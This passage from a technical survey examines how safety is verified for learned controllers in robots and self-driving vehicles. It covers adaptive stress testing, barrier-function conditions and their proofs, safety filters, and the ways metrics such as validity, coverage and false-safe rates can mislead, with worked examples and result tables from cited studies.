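where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term is expensive for small tests. In the drone example W_max is about 2, so with β = 5% the term alone is 1.7% after 1,000 flights, far above the estimate of 0.01%. In their own test on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, a million samples gave a bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. The advantage was larger in the braking example, where their method could locate the failures more accurately.

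An adaptive search drops the weights and only looks for failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the rule-based planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in, with noise in the perceived position of the other vehicle. Ordinary sampling found no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which puts the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at 0.15% for that scenario and noise model. They then used adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose noise that causes collisions but is as likely as possible. The adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A generative model trained on the most dangerous noise patterns caused collisions in about 3% of episodes.

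Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues got collision rates from 3% to 100% against the same planner by varying the adversary's training settings. To estimate a crash rate from the collisions, a tester would have to discount each one by how much more likely the search had made it.

The collisions are still useful as counterexamples, since a single one disproves the claim that the planner never crashes under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues class five of the nine collisions found by the generative model as planner failures, because the truck's brakes could still have prevented them. But a search that found no collisions would prove little, and even a successful search can miss most of the ways a system fails. Delecki and colleagues note that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, and Warner and colleagues saw the same tendency in their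 adversary. The generative model's collisions were more varied than the adversary's and involved noise that was much more likely to occur.

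## Barrier-function conditions

A barrier function can prove a claim about every state without any test runs. It is a function h of the state whose rate of change along the closed loop is ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)), and it has to meet three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. ḣ(x) + κ(h(x)) ≥ 0 at every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

Here κ is a class-K function, meaning it is continuous and strictly increasing, with κ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is κ(h) = γh with γ > 0. The inequality for ḣ is the rate condition, and its left side is the barrier residual. If all three conditions hold, every run starts in the set C where h ≥ 0, never leaves C, and so never reaches an unsafe state.

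In the lane example, the margin 1 − |y| measures violations well but fails as a barrier function. If a car at the line points outward, the margin shrinks whatever the steering angle, because steering changes the heading first and the position only later. A better choice is the room left after steering back as hard as possible, which follows from the earlier formula for recoverable states. For the left-hand line and a car that points left by an angle θ, it is

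h = 1 − y − R(1 − cos θ)

where y is the distance left of centre and R is 57 metres for the 5-degree steering limit. (For a car that points right, h is 1 − y, and the right-hand line has a mirror-image function.) While the car steers back at full lock, y grows exactly as fast as R(1 − cos θ) shrinks, so ḣ = 0. If the network never steers, θ stays constant and ḣ = −v sin θ. The rate condition then fails at h = 0.

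### Why the state cannot leave the set

The boundary argument goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Suppose a trajectory leaves C. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment with h = 0 before h turns negative. At that moment κ(h) = 0, so the rate condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0. If ḣ is strictly positive, h must be positive just afterwards, which contradicts the assumption that the trajectory leaves C.

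A trajectory can still leave C when ḣ = 0 at the boundary. For example, if ẋ = 2√|x| and h = −x, then ḣ = 0 at x = 0, but the solution x = t² starts there and leaves C. Nagumo ruled out such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which requires the velocities at two states to differ by at most K times the distance between them. Let d be the distance from the state to C. The velocity at the nearest point of C doesn't point out of C, so ḋ ≤ Kd at the actual state. This means that d·e^(−Kt) never increases. It is zero for a trajectory that starts in C, so d stays zero.

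The argument also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. If h = −x³ and ẋ = 1, then ḣ = −3x² is zero at x = 0, so the boundary condition holds, but the state still crosses the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that an earlier statement of the main theorem omitted this requirement, although its proof relied on it.

For κ(h) = γh there is a second proof, by comparison with exponential decay. By the product rule,

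d/dt [e^(γt) h] = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0

so e^(γt)h never falls below its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

With h(0) = 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, at least 5 centimetres remain after 3 seconds. A run that starts with h > 0 therefore can't reach the boundary in finite time. For a run that starts at h = 0, the boundary argument is still necessary unless the rate condition also holds just outside C. If it holds there with κ(h) = γh, the same inequality shows that a violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). Ames and colleagues note that this is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the set.

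Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout C, so h could never fall and a car at the lane's centre could never move towards the edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed the less restrictive conditions that most later work builds on, and demonstrated them on cruise control and lane keeping. Under the condition ḣ ≥ −γh with γ = 1, a car half a metre from the edge may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a car 10 centimetres away at up to 0.1 metres per second.

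Ong and colleagues state that, for smooth enough systems, C is forward-invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, so invariance depends only on the boundary. If the sets on which h exceeds a given level are also compact (closed and bounded), then every forward-invariant C has some κ that satisfies the rate condition throughout, though not necessarily the κ that the engineer picked.

For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is

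h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Applying the stepwise condition h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k) k times from x₀ gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ h(x₀), which is non-negative if h(x₀) is. With γ = 0.1, h may decrease by at most a tenth of its value per step. With γ = 1, h only has to be non-negative at the next step. A γ above 1 would let h turn negative. The condition has no derivatives, so h doesn't have to be smooth, but the condition doesn't cover the states between steps.

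### Some input, or the network's input

A control barrier function meets a weaker requirement. At each state, some admissible input u must satisfy ∇h(x) · f(x, u) + κ(h(x)) ≥ 0, whether or not the network returns that input. The lane function meets this requirement with any κ, because full opposite lock is always available and gives ḣ = 0. A control barrier function therefore proves only that C is control-invariant. The network's output has to satisfy the inequality for C to be forward-invariant.

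A controller can perform its task well and still fail the barrier condition. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) simulates a pendulum that a motor must balance upright, with an ellipse of angles and speeds as the safe set. A standard controller brings the pendulum upright but takes it out of the ellipse on the way, even though the ellipse has a valid control barrier function.

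For many natural safety margins, as for 1 − |y|, the input doesn't appear in ḣ. A common remedy is to define ψ = ḣ + γ₁h and choose inputs that satisfy ψ̇ + γ₂ψ ≥ 0. If the starting state satisfies both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, the comparison argument implies that ψ stays non-negative, and applying it again gives the same result for h. The extra requirement ḣ + 3h ≥ 0 in the obstacle test of Pan and colleagues has the form ψ ≥ 0, with γ₁ = 3.

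### The safety filter

A safety filter turns a control barrier function into a guarantee for the actual closed loop. At each control step it takes the network's output and finds the closest input that satisfies the rate condition:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) + κ(h(x)) ≥ 0

If the input enters the dynamics linearly, so that f(x, u) = a(x) + g(x)u, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. For one constraint and no limits on the input, Ong and colleagues give a formula for the solution. Let r be the residual with the network's own output, and let b = ∇h · g be the effect of the input on ḣ. The filter leaves the output unchanged if r ≥ 0, and otherwise adds −r·b/‖b‖².

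For example, a robot with ẋ = u approaches a wall at x = 1, with h = 1 − x and γ = 1. At x = 0.5 the network returns a speed of 0.8. The residual is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 and b = −1, so the filter lowers the speed to 0.5. The guarantee applies to the network and filter together, so a perfect record with the filter on doesn't show that the network is safe without it.

Because real actuators have limits, the filter may find no admissible input that meets the constraint. The feasibility rate is the share of control steps at which the program has a solution. When the barrier constraint is strict, an infeasible step means the guarantee no longer holds, because no available input satisfies the rate condition there.

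A high feasibility rate is much weaker evidence of safety if the program may relax the safety constraint. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a simulated racing car from a learned model, a learned barrier function and a learned or conventional planner. The program was feasible at all 74,590 control steps in the 120 episodes for which they recorded solver data. But only the actuator limits are strict, because each barrier constraint contains a slack variable that lets the program break it in exchange for a penalty. They prove that this program always has a solution as long as the inputs start within their limits, however inaccurate the learned barrier function is. The 100% rate therefore confirms that the solver works as designed, but isn't evidence that the car stays on the track. The size of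 the slack, and how often it is above zero, would be more informative.

The better evidence for this filter comes from its runs. At 4 metres per second, the planner alone hit something or left the track in 12 of 200 episodes on new layouts; with the filter, it did so in none. The number of successful runs hardly changed (169 against 168), although the car stalled more often. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lose grip and the filter steers the car into the wall, even though the proof of feasibility covers those steps.

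### Reading a residual from a run

A tester can log the residual ḣ + κ(h) during a run. If the run started in C and the residual was never negative, the comparison argument shows that the run stayed in C. Logging h shows this more directly, and neither log covers states the run didn't visit.

A negative residual doesn't mean that the system left C, or even that it will. Suppose the robot approaches the wall at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, ẋ = k(1 − x). With h = 1 − x,

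ḣ = −k(1 − x) = −kh

so the residual is (γ − k)h. For k = 3 and γ = 1 it equals −2h, which is negative at every point in front of the wall. Yet the solution is x(t) = 1 − (1 − x(0))e^(−3t), which never passes 1. The rate condition fails all the time and the robot is perfectly safe. Only κ is badly chosen: with γ = 3 or more, the condition holds everywhere for the same robot on the same path.

The residual can also stay positive until shortly before a violation. The car that never steers and starts one degree off straight loses about 10 centimetres of room per second. With γ = 1, its residual turns negative when about 10 centimetres are left, one second before h reaches zero. With γ = 10, it turns negative only a tenth of a second before h reaches zero.

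| System | γ (per second) | Share of run with negative residual | Leaves C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot approaching the wall, k = 3 | 1 | 100% | No |
| Robot approaching the wall, k = 3 | 3 | 0% | No |
| Car that never steers, until h = 0 | 1 | 11% | Yes |
| Car that never steers, until h = 0 | 10 | 1% | Yes |

The car that drives out of its lane has a much lower violation rate than the robot that never touches the wall. Reports of the violation rate for the rate condition should therefore include κ, and when the rate is high, evaluators should check the condition at the boundary before concluding that the controller is unsafe. The robot passes this check because ḣ = 0 at h = 0.

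Ong and colleagues study filters that avoid a bad κ by choosing a multiplier ω ≥ 0 at each state and requiring only ḣ ≥ −ωκ(h). In the wall example with γ = 1, ω = 3 is enough. They prove that, for smooth enough systems, a set is forward-invariant exactly when such a multiplier exists. But in the interior of C, a large enough ω satisfies the inequality whatever the controller does, so a residual computed with a free ω tests the controller only on the boundary.

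### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the dynamics model f is correct, because ḣ depends on f. Vamsi and colleagues also tested a filter with a barrier function derived by hand for a simpler car, one without tyre slip or actuator lag. With this filter, the racing car had 58 unsafe episodes in 200 at 3.5 metres per second and 70 in 200 at 4 metres per second. Without a filter, the planner had 1 and 12. A safety filter with the wrong model can thus be much worse than no filter. A tester can look for such errors by comparing the model's predicted ḣ with the logged change in h.

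The boundary argument requires h to be differentiable and the closed loop to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a filter's output meets this requirement. Some controllers jump between inputs, which makes it unclear what counts as a trajectory. For networks that do this, *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows the velocity at a jump to be any weighted average of the velocities on either side. The set stays invariant because the rate condition is linear in the input, so a weighted average of inputs that satisfy the condition also satisfies it.

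The barrier-function condition assumes that the controller knows the exact state. If the robot's sensor reads its position 5 centimetres too low, the robot approaches a reading of x = 1 and ends up at 1.05, inside the wall. The residual computed from the sensor's readings would look the same as in a safe run. Requiring h to stay above a margin that covers the largest sensor error would prevent the collision.

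*The actuators must be strong enough to satisfy the condition.* Suppose an engineer computes the lane function for a 20-degree steering limit, which gives R = 13.7 metres, but the car can steer only 5 degrees. At h = 0 with an outward heading, steering back as far as possible gives ḣ = −0.76 v sin θ, which is negative, so no available input satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues describe a way to build the actuator limits into h. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and sets h(x) to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began at x. The lane function has this form, with steering back as the manoeuvre. Vamsi and colleagues label their training states similarly, by simulating 22 manoeuvres and keeping the best result. Among states outside an obstacle, they found that a collision was already unavoidable in 0.34% of those at speeds below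 1 metre per second and 4.37% of those above 4 metres per second.

*The controller acts continuously.* A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next reading. Let the robot at the wall hold each speed command for 0.5 seconds, with k = 3. In that time it moves 0.5 × 3h = 1.5h, so

h(next) = h − 1.5h = −0.5h

and it leaves the set. From x = 0 it goes to 1.5, then back to 0.75, then to 1.125. In continuous time, the same controller satisfies the rate condition everywhere with γ = 3. If the robot holds each command for τ seconds, then h(next) = (1 − kτ)h, so it stays in the set only if kτ ≤ 1. Here it needs a new command at least every third of a second.

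For other systems, suppose the rate condition with κ(h) = γh holds at a reading, and ḣ can fall by at most c per second until the next one. Then s seconds after the reading

h ≥ (1 − γs)h₀ − cs²/2

where h₀ is the value at the reading. With c = 2 metres per second squared, the last term is 1 centimetre for readings 0.1 seconds apart and 0.4 millimetres for readings 0.02 seconds apart. A margin of that size, together with γτ ≤ 1, covers the gap.

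*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) reports such dips in its own tests. The method makes the safety filter the last layer of a neural network, so that training can adjust both the proposed input and the multiplier on κ. In one test, cars merge from two roads and each must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. When the network learned from an optimal controller, which drives exactly at the limit for part of the run, the gap could dip slightly below 1.8 seconds. When it learned from a more cautious controller, the gap stayed above the limit for all 10 trained networks. The paper attributes the dips to movement between samples and lists this as a limitation, although its theorem states that the network guarantees safety.

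### Disturbances of bounded size

A small disturbance need not destroy the guarantee completely. Input-to-state safety is the property that a bounded disturbance enlarges the set that the system stays in by a bounded amount. Suppose a disturbance of size at most D adds to the input. In the definition given by *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), the rate condition weakens to

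ḣ ≥ −κ(h) − ι(D)

where ι is another increasing function that is zero at zero. For κ(h) = γh, the comparison argument applied to h + ι(D)/γ shows that a run starting in C always satisfies

h(t) ≥ −ι(D)/γ

If a gust can increase the robot's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second and the filter uses γ = 1, the robot may go up to 10 centimetres past x = 1. With γ = 2, the limit is 5 centimetres. A larger γ reduces the overshoot, but it also lets the robot approach faster and requires more frequent commands, because γτ ≤ 1.

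The 2018 paper also proposes adding a correction to the input, equal to b = ∇h · g, that pushes h upward. This raises ḣ by ‖b‖², while the disturbance lowers it by at most ‖b‖D. The net change, ‖b‖² − ‖b‖D, is never below −D²/4, so ι(D) = D²/4, and the guaranteed overshoot with γ = 1 falls from 10 centimetres to 2.5 millimetres. But in the wall example the correction subtracts a metre per second from every command, and without a gust the robot would stop about a metre short of the wall. The designer therefore has to scale the correction to the disturbance.

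Alan and colleagues tested this approach on a full-size automated truck that had to keep its distance from a vehicle braking hard in front of it. A filter that had kept the truck safe in simulation failed in the experiment because the real braking system didn't respond as modeled. They measured the difference between the real and modeled responses, treated it as a disturbance and strengthened the filter accordingly. The truck then braked early and hard enough to keep a safe distance.

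Another metric is the largest disturbance that can't push the state out of the set. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) calculates it for learned models that have a built-in notion of energy. On the boundary of a low-energy region, the model loses energy at a known rate, and an input can add energy only in proportion to its size. At each boundary point, the loss rate divided by the proportionality factor gives the size of the largest input that can't push the state out there. The smallest of these values over the whole boundary is the limit for the region. This guarantee covers only the learned model, and extending it to the physical system requires a bound on how far the two differ.

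### The conditions as training losses

To train h and the controller together, engineers can turn each condition into a penalty that is zero when the condition holds with a small margin ε:

- max(0, ε − h(x)) at sampled starting states
- max(0, ε + h(x)) at sampled unsafe states
- max(0, ε − ḣ(x) − κ(h(x))) at sampled states with h(x) ≥ 0

The loss is the sum of the average penalties. Since ḣ depends on the controller's output, training can reduce the loss by changing either h or the controller. Without the margin, the function h = 0 everywhere would have zero loss, even though its set h ≥ 0 includes every unsafe state.

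A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states. If the rate condition fails in a region that covers one part in 100,000 of the state space, 10,000 random samples have a 90% chance of missing it. But a controller that steers every run towards the same goal could take all of them through that region. Ruling out such a region requires a bound on how much the residual can change between samples, or a formal proof for the network.

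In practice the loss often stays above zero, because training trades off the penalties against the task. Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter with SABLAS, which uses such penalties for safety and for input limits. On a simple benchmark from the SABLAS paper, SABLAS kept within the input limits in 53.38% of 100 episodes, while the filter with strict limits did so in all 100. SABLAS reached the goal more often (89% versus 71%).

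Training with the filter in place avoids this trade-off for the rate condition, since the filter corrects every output. The computation needed to get gradients through the filter had mostly limited this approach to systems with at most 16 state variables. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, used an approximate gradient that takes less computation, and trained controllers for groups of simulated vehicles with up to 1,200 state variables. Zhao and colleagues replace the quadratic program with a final layer that changes any output that breaks the rate condition into one that satisfies it. In one of their tests, an ordinary network trained with a heavy penalty still broke some constraints, while theirs broke none. Both methods need a valid control barrier function before training starts.

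## The share of states where the conditions hold

A learned barrier function usually violates the conditions somewhere, so a pass-or-fail test would reject nearly all of them, whether they fail in one small region or almost everywhere. Some researchers therefore measure the share of the state space, or of the set's boundary, where the conditions hold.

### Validity and coverage

Tan and colleagues draw states at random and apply two tests to each:

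1. If the state is unsafe, h(x) must be negative.
2. If h(x) ≥ 0, some input u must give h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x).

Validity is the share of sampled states that pass both tests. Coverage is the share that the function classifies as safe, meaning h(x) ≥ 0. The ideal function has the highest coverage possible with 100% validity. Its coverage can't exceed the share of recoverable states.

Because the second test accepts any input that works, validity grades h as a control barrier function, not the closed loop.

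In the CartPole experiments described earlier, h is V − 50, where V is the network's estimate of how long the system can stay safe. Each step without a violation earns a reward of 1, the first violation ends the episode, and each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before. A state from which the system can stay safe forever is worth 100, and one from which it must fail within k steps is worth at most 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ). With exact estimates, h would be negative at every state where failure within 68 steps is unavoidable.

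Tan and colleagues trained five versions of the network, with five seeds each, and used γ = 0.1. "Bounded" versions can only output values between 0 and 100. "Supervised" versions also learn from sampled unsafe states, most of which the controller never visits because episodes end at the first violation. For three of the versions, the averages were:

| Network | Task return | Validity | Coverage | Return as a filter |
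|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 47.6% | 76.7% | 9.4 |
| Bounded | 500 | 75.2% | 47.7% | 21.3 |
| Plain, supervised | 465 | 60.3% | 59.5% | 21.3 |

The remaining two versions were both bounded and supervised, and both reached about 100% validity. One trained from varied starting states, like the three in the table, and the other from CartPole's usual starting states. The varied starts increased coverage, but it stayed below that of the networks with lower validity.

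The last column comes from a test in which h was used to filter the actions of a random controller. The filter let a random action through if its estimated value was at least 50, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The maximum return per episode was 500, so all three networks in the table were poor filters. The second and third had the same average return despite a 15-point difference in validity, though their results varied a lot between seeds. Networks with higher validity were generally better filters, but even the best had violations in some episodes. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, which provides only statistical evidence that the conditions hold.

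### How validity can mislead

A state with h(x) < 0 passes both tests automatically, so only covered states can fail. If c is the coverage and v is the share of covered states that fail either test, then

validity = 1 − cv

A function can therefore raise its validity by covering less.

| Coverage c | Failing share of covered states v | Validity 1 − cv | Covered and passing c(1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
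| 50% | 10% | 95% | 45% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 0% | undefined | 100% | 0% |

The two functions have the same validity, but the first is wrong about a tenth of the states it classes as safe and the second is wrong about half of them. The function h = −1 everywhere has perfect validity but is useless. Reporting coverage next to validity lets readers detect these problems, but they have to do the division themselves.

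Applied to the CartPole averages, v = (1 − validity)/c is about 68% for the plain network, 52% for the bounded one and 67% for the supervised one. More than half of the states that the "75% valid" network classed as safe failed a test. Supervision raised the plain network's validity by 13 points but hardly changed v, so nearly all of the gain came from covering fewer states. (These are ratios of averages over five seeds, so they are approximate.)

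Both metrics also depend on the region from which the tester draws the states. CartPole has four state variables, so doubling the range of each makes the region 16 times as large. If the plain network's h is negative at all the added states, its coverage falls from 76.7% to 4.8% and its validity rises from 47.6% to 96.7%, although the function and the failing share v stay the same.

The scale of h also matters, and it made the second test stricter for the bounded networks. For the plain networks, h is V − 50. For the bounded ones, Tan and colleagues use the number that the network computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 100. If that number drops from 5 to 4 in one step, the 20% fall fails the second test. If h were V − 50, the same step would take it from 49.3 to 48.2, a fall of about 2%, which passes.

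### Shares of the boundary

Since forward invariance depends only on the boundary, where h = 0, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, measure the share of the boundary that passes. They call h an ε-barrier function if it has the right sign on safe and unsafe states and ḣ > 0 everywhere on the boundary except in a gap G, with

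area of G / area of the boundary ≤ ε

For a system with two state variables, the boundary is a curve and its "area" is a length. States far outside the set can improve validity but not this figure. Because ḣ depends on the network's actual output, the condition applies to the closed loop.

To find the gap, Qin, Weng and Gao divide the space around the boundary into small cells and keep those in which h may change sign. For each of these cells they calculate a range that contains every possible value of the gradient of h, and combine it with a range for the car's motion. If the lowest resulting value of ḣ is positive, the cell counts as certified. They tested neural controllers that keep a simulated car on a track:

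| Simulator | State variables in h | Target speed | Retraining rounds | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic model, no tyre slip | 3 of 3 | 30 m/s | 50 | 99.05% |
| Dynamic model with tyre slip | 2 of 5 | 10 m/s | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS, a detailed racing simulator | 2 of many | 20 m/s | 587 | 91.14% |

A cell can fail certification without containing a violation, because the calculated ranges may be too wide. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) certified 35.1% of test boxes for one learned function when each box had a side of 0.1, and 99.6% when the side was 0.00125. A certified share therefore depends on the resolution of the check as well as the quality of the function.

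A certified cell isn't fully proved either. The range for the gradient is rigorous, but Qin, Weng and Gao treat the simulator as a black box and estimate the car's motion from finite differences. They run the simulator briefly from the middle of the cell and from one neighbouring point per state variable, then assume the motion changes almost linearly in between. They could miss a sharp change in the network's steering between those points.

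In the two harder simulators, h depends only on the car's distance from the centre of the track and its heading. The check also needs the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, so it copies them from the most similar state in recorded drives. Qin, Weng and Gao justify this by observing that these quantities vary little near the boundary. But a car that arrives there unusually fast has the same h as a normal one and may be unable to turn back. The 86.4% and 91.14% are therefore the shares of a curve in two dimensions where the conditions hold, given typical values of the other quantities.

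"Safe" also has a different meaning here than it did earlier. In the training data, states that the controller visited are labelled safe, and sampled states unlike them are labelled unsafe. When the check finds a boundary state where ḣ is negative, the procedure relabels that state according to its neighbours and trains h again. For the dynamic model, this reduced the failing part of the boundary from more than half to 13.6%. Since each round moves the boundary, some of the improvement may come from the new set being easier to certify. An engineer who wants the car to stay in its lane must check separately that the final set lies inside the lane.

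### Why 99% of the boundary is not 99% safe

Suppose a robot has to stay inside a circle with a radius of one metre and drives round the circle's centre once per second. The controller pushes it inward along 99% of the edge. Along the other 1%, a stretch of about 6 centimetres, a slope pushes it outward at 1 metre per second. In the hundredth of a second it takes to cross this stretch, the robot moves one centimetre outward.

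The certified share is the same whether the controller otherwise keeps the robot half a centimetre or half a metre inside the edge. At half a centimetre, the robot leaves the circle on its first lap and the run safety rate is 0%, while at half a metre it never comes near the gap and the rate is 100%.

Even if each approach to the edge happened at a random place, independently of the others, the chance of survival would be 99% for one approach and 37% for 100.

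To turn a gap into a probability, a tester has to know how often the system gets there. Let p(x, t) be the probability density of the state at time t and v_out(x) the speed at which the system moves outward through the boundary at x, or zero if it moves inward. The expected number of exits in a run of length T is

∫₀ᵀ ∫_G p(x, t) v_out(x) dA dt

and the probability of leaving at least once can't exceed this number. The value of ε limits only the area of G. A feedback controller can concentrate the density anywhere, and one that drives close to the limits concentrates it near the boundary.

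Qin, Weng and Gao acknowledge that an ε-barrier function doesn't imply safety in the usual sense, and they call the gap a "leaking" area. They argue that the function is still useful because the method shows where the gap is, so an engineer can work backwards to the states that might reach it and build a monitor that asks a human driver to take over in time. Their example marks the states on an inner contour of h from which the car could reach the gap within 50 time steps on the sharpest bends. This works well for a car that rarely comes near the gap, but the alarm would sound on every lap for the robot that circles just inside the edge.

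They also sampled starting states inside the boundary and simulated several steps with the neural controller and two conventional ones. The neural controller left the set least often. This supports the certified share, but it doesn't show that the conventional controllers are less safe, because the set was fitted to the neural controller's drives.

### False-safe and false-unsafe rates

Simulating from sampled states also gives a way to grade h directly. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, does this for 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 13 state variables, using these figures:

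- The false-safe rate is the share of covered states from which the simulated run has a violation.
- The false-unsafe rate is the share of uncovered states from which the run has none.
- The volume ratio is the share of the sampled region that h covers, which is the same as coverage.
- The effective safe volume is the volume ratio multiplied by (1 − false-safe rate).

Unlike validity, the false-safe rate counts only covered states, so covering fewer states doesn't dilute the failures. It also takes the whole run into account, so a state that passes the one-step test is still false-safe if the system later reaches a gap. For the robot that settles half a centimetre from the edge, the 1% gap makes every starting state false-safe.

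Derajić compared three ways to train h. The first uses only an equation that the correct function must satisfy, but many useless constant functions also satisfy it. The other two add labels from a search for inputs that keep the system safe. One search samples from all possible inputs, and the other tries only extreme ones, such as full torque in either direction. In the table, a dash means h covered no states in any of the five training runs.

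| System | Search for labels | False-safe | False-unsafe | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | None | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Inverted pendulum | All inputs | 0.00% | 15.96% | 0.08 |
| Inverted pendulum | Extreme inputs | 0.00% | 1.11% | 0.22 |
| Landing rocket | None | 76.45% | 0.13% | 0.09 |
| Landing rocket | All inputs | 56.41% | 2.95% | 0.02 |
| Landing rocket | Extreme inputs | 1.17% | 5.95% | 0.24 |
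| Quadruped body | None | 99.98% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Quadruped body | All inputs | – | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Quadruped body | Extreme inputs | 0.07% | 3.14% | 0.07 |

*VertexCBF* (2026) also presents an extreme-input search. With this search, the false-safe rate was below 1.2% on all 15 systems, and the effective safe volume was the highest or tied for the highest on each. On the pendulum, both searches produced a function with no false-safe states, but one function covered less than half as much as the other, so the false-safe rate needs to be reported with a measure of size.

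For the rocket and the quadruped body, the worst functions have the lowest false-unsafe rates. In each simulated run, the policy always applies the input that raises h fastest. If h is badly wrong, this policy fails from almost every state, including recoverable ones, so almost no state outside the covered set counts as false-unsafe. Derajić therefore warns that a low rate alone doesn't show that the covered set is close to the largest possible one.

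Derajić could compare the covered set with a numerical solution for the seven systems with at most four state variables. The volume the two sets share, divided by the volume of their union, was between 93% and 99.8% for the functions trained with extreme inputs. For the pendulum it was 96%, compared with 34% with the other search.

Derajić lists further limits. The simulations stop after a fixed time, so they miss later violations. The deployed robot follows a safety filter rather than the policy used in the test, and the filter may relax the barrier constraint for a penalty. Training runs in which h covers nothing are left out of the average false-safe rate but count as zero in the effective safe volume. That volume depends on the region the tester chose, so it can be used to rank functions for one system but not to compare systems. The 0.07 for the quadruped body therefore doesn't mean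 that its function is worse than the pendulum's.

### Size and reliability together

An engineer can lower the false-safe rate of almost any function by requiring h ≥ δ for some positive margin δ instead of h ≥ 0, but this makes the set smaller. A fair comparison between functions therefore has to hold either the false-safe rate or the set size equal. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) shrinks each learned set until a statistical test supports a safety rate of 99.9%, then estimates the remaining volume from a million random states. For a margin chosen in advance, the zero-failure rule requires about 37,000 runs without a violation to support that rate at the paper's confidence level. The 99.9% is a share of starting states, so one start in a thousand may still end in a violation.

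*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a similar verified volume at 99%. It uses this metric because, as Derajić also warns, false-safe and false-unsafe rates don't allow a fair comparison between methods. Those rates measure how well a learned function agrees with its own policy.

*ConDR* (2026) errs on the side of caution by design, so its low error rate could come only from forbidding a larger region. To check this, the paper uses the same idea and shifts every method's threshold until all of them miss the same share of truly unsafe states. ConDR then forbids a smaller region than the methods it builds on in a standard aircraft-avoidance problem with three state variables, and a region of almost equal size in a version with six. When used as a safety filter in the three-variable problem, ConDR had no collisions. The other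 methods needed an extra margin to avoid collisions, and with that margin they overrode the controller 60% to 80% more often.

Instead of volume as a share of an arbitrary region, a paper can report recovery, the share of the true safe set that h covers. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports both recovery and the collision rate from covered states. It computes the true safe set on a grid for a car model with three state variables. That isn't possible for a quadrotor with ten, so the paper counts a state as safe if at least one of about a thousand sampled input sequences avoids every obstacle. This test misses states from which only an unusual manoeuvre avoids a collision, so a recovery of 100% wouldn't mean that h covers every safe state.

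### Small regions that matter

Evenly drawn samples can miss a region that the system visits all the time. *Contract2Reach* (2026) describes an extreme case with 40 state variables. It plots slices of the state space by fixing most of the variables and varying the rest. On some slices, an earlier method classes every state as safe or every state as unsafe. Such slices fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so these errors hardly affect the false-safe rate. The paper's new method draws a boundary between safe and unsafe states on every slice, yet its overall false-safe rate is higher.

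Bhave and Khound found a region of this kind in a quadrotor's most ordinary state. They train a barrier function for a single spherical obstacle, in coordinates relative to that obstacle, and reuse it for every obstacle on a map. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, they checked the rate condition only at sampled states in a thin band around the boundary. They did this for two sets of coordinates, first at random states and then at hover, where the quadrotor isn't rotating:

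| Coordinates | Random states that pass | Hover states that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nine summary quantities | 99.97% | 69.61% |
| Position, velocity and gravity as seen from the quadrotor | 99.98% | 99.06% |

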